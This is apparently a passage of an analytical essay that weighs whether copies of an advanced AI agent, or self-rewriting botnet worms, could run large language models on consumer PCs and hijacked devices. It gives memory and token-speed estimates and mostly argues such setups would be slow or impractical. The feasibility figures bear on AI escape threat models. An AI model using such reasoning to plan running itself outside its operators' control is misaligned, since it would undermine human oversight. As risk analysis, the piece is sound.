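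With 40 million H100-equivalents in the world, one ten-millionth of the total is four H100s. Dividing 15% of the total by a million, without rounding, gives six. The conclusion about PCs looks right either way, because six H100s have the rated speed of nearly 100 RTX 5070s and 40 times the memory of a single RTX 5070.

But the method probably understates the hardware that a copy needs. Batching lets many copies of an agent share one set of parameters, so dividing the chips by the copies gives each copy's average share of the chips, which can be much smaller than the smallest machine able to hold the model. Kimi K3 needs three servers with a total of 24 H100s just to load, even if those servers can then run hundreds of copies. This strengthens the case against PCs, and fewer servers would be able to host Agent-2 than the commenter supposes.

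The claim becomes less secure over time. On one programming test, the model Krause ran on a phone already scores close to the best models of a year earlier. If that pattern continues, a model as capable as this year's best might run on some PCs about a year from now, but it would be slower and could handle few tasks at once.

### Would a botnet run very large models?

The LessWrong post *Defense Against The Super-Worms* predicts that botnets will soon run language models spread across their devices. Its author considers it obvious that such a network could run more than one model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3 model.

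The author is right about memory, and even too cautious. The model needs about 203 GB at half a byte per parameter. On the middle estimates, the boxes have room for about 12,000 copies, the ordinary PCs for nearly 8,000 and the gaming PCs for almost 800. Volunteers have already used Petals to run BLOOM spread across many computers.

The main weakness is speed. Spread over 203 television boxes, the model would take about 95 seconds per token, or eight hours for a 300-token answer. The same answer would take about half an hour on 26 ordinary PCs and about six minutes on 17 gaming PCs. The author imagines networks that rewrite their own code as defenders remove them, and each attempt would take thousands of tokens. The television boxes would need more than a day to generate a thousand, and several would almost certainly drop out of the chain before they finished.

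Linked gaming PCs might be fast enough for work that can tolerate delays, but there would be little reason to link them. The largest Llama 3 model dates from 2024, and newer models that fit on one computer are better at programming. An operator with 17 gaming PCs would get more and better text by running a separate copy of a recent small model on each than by linking them to run an old large one.
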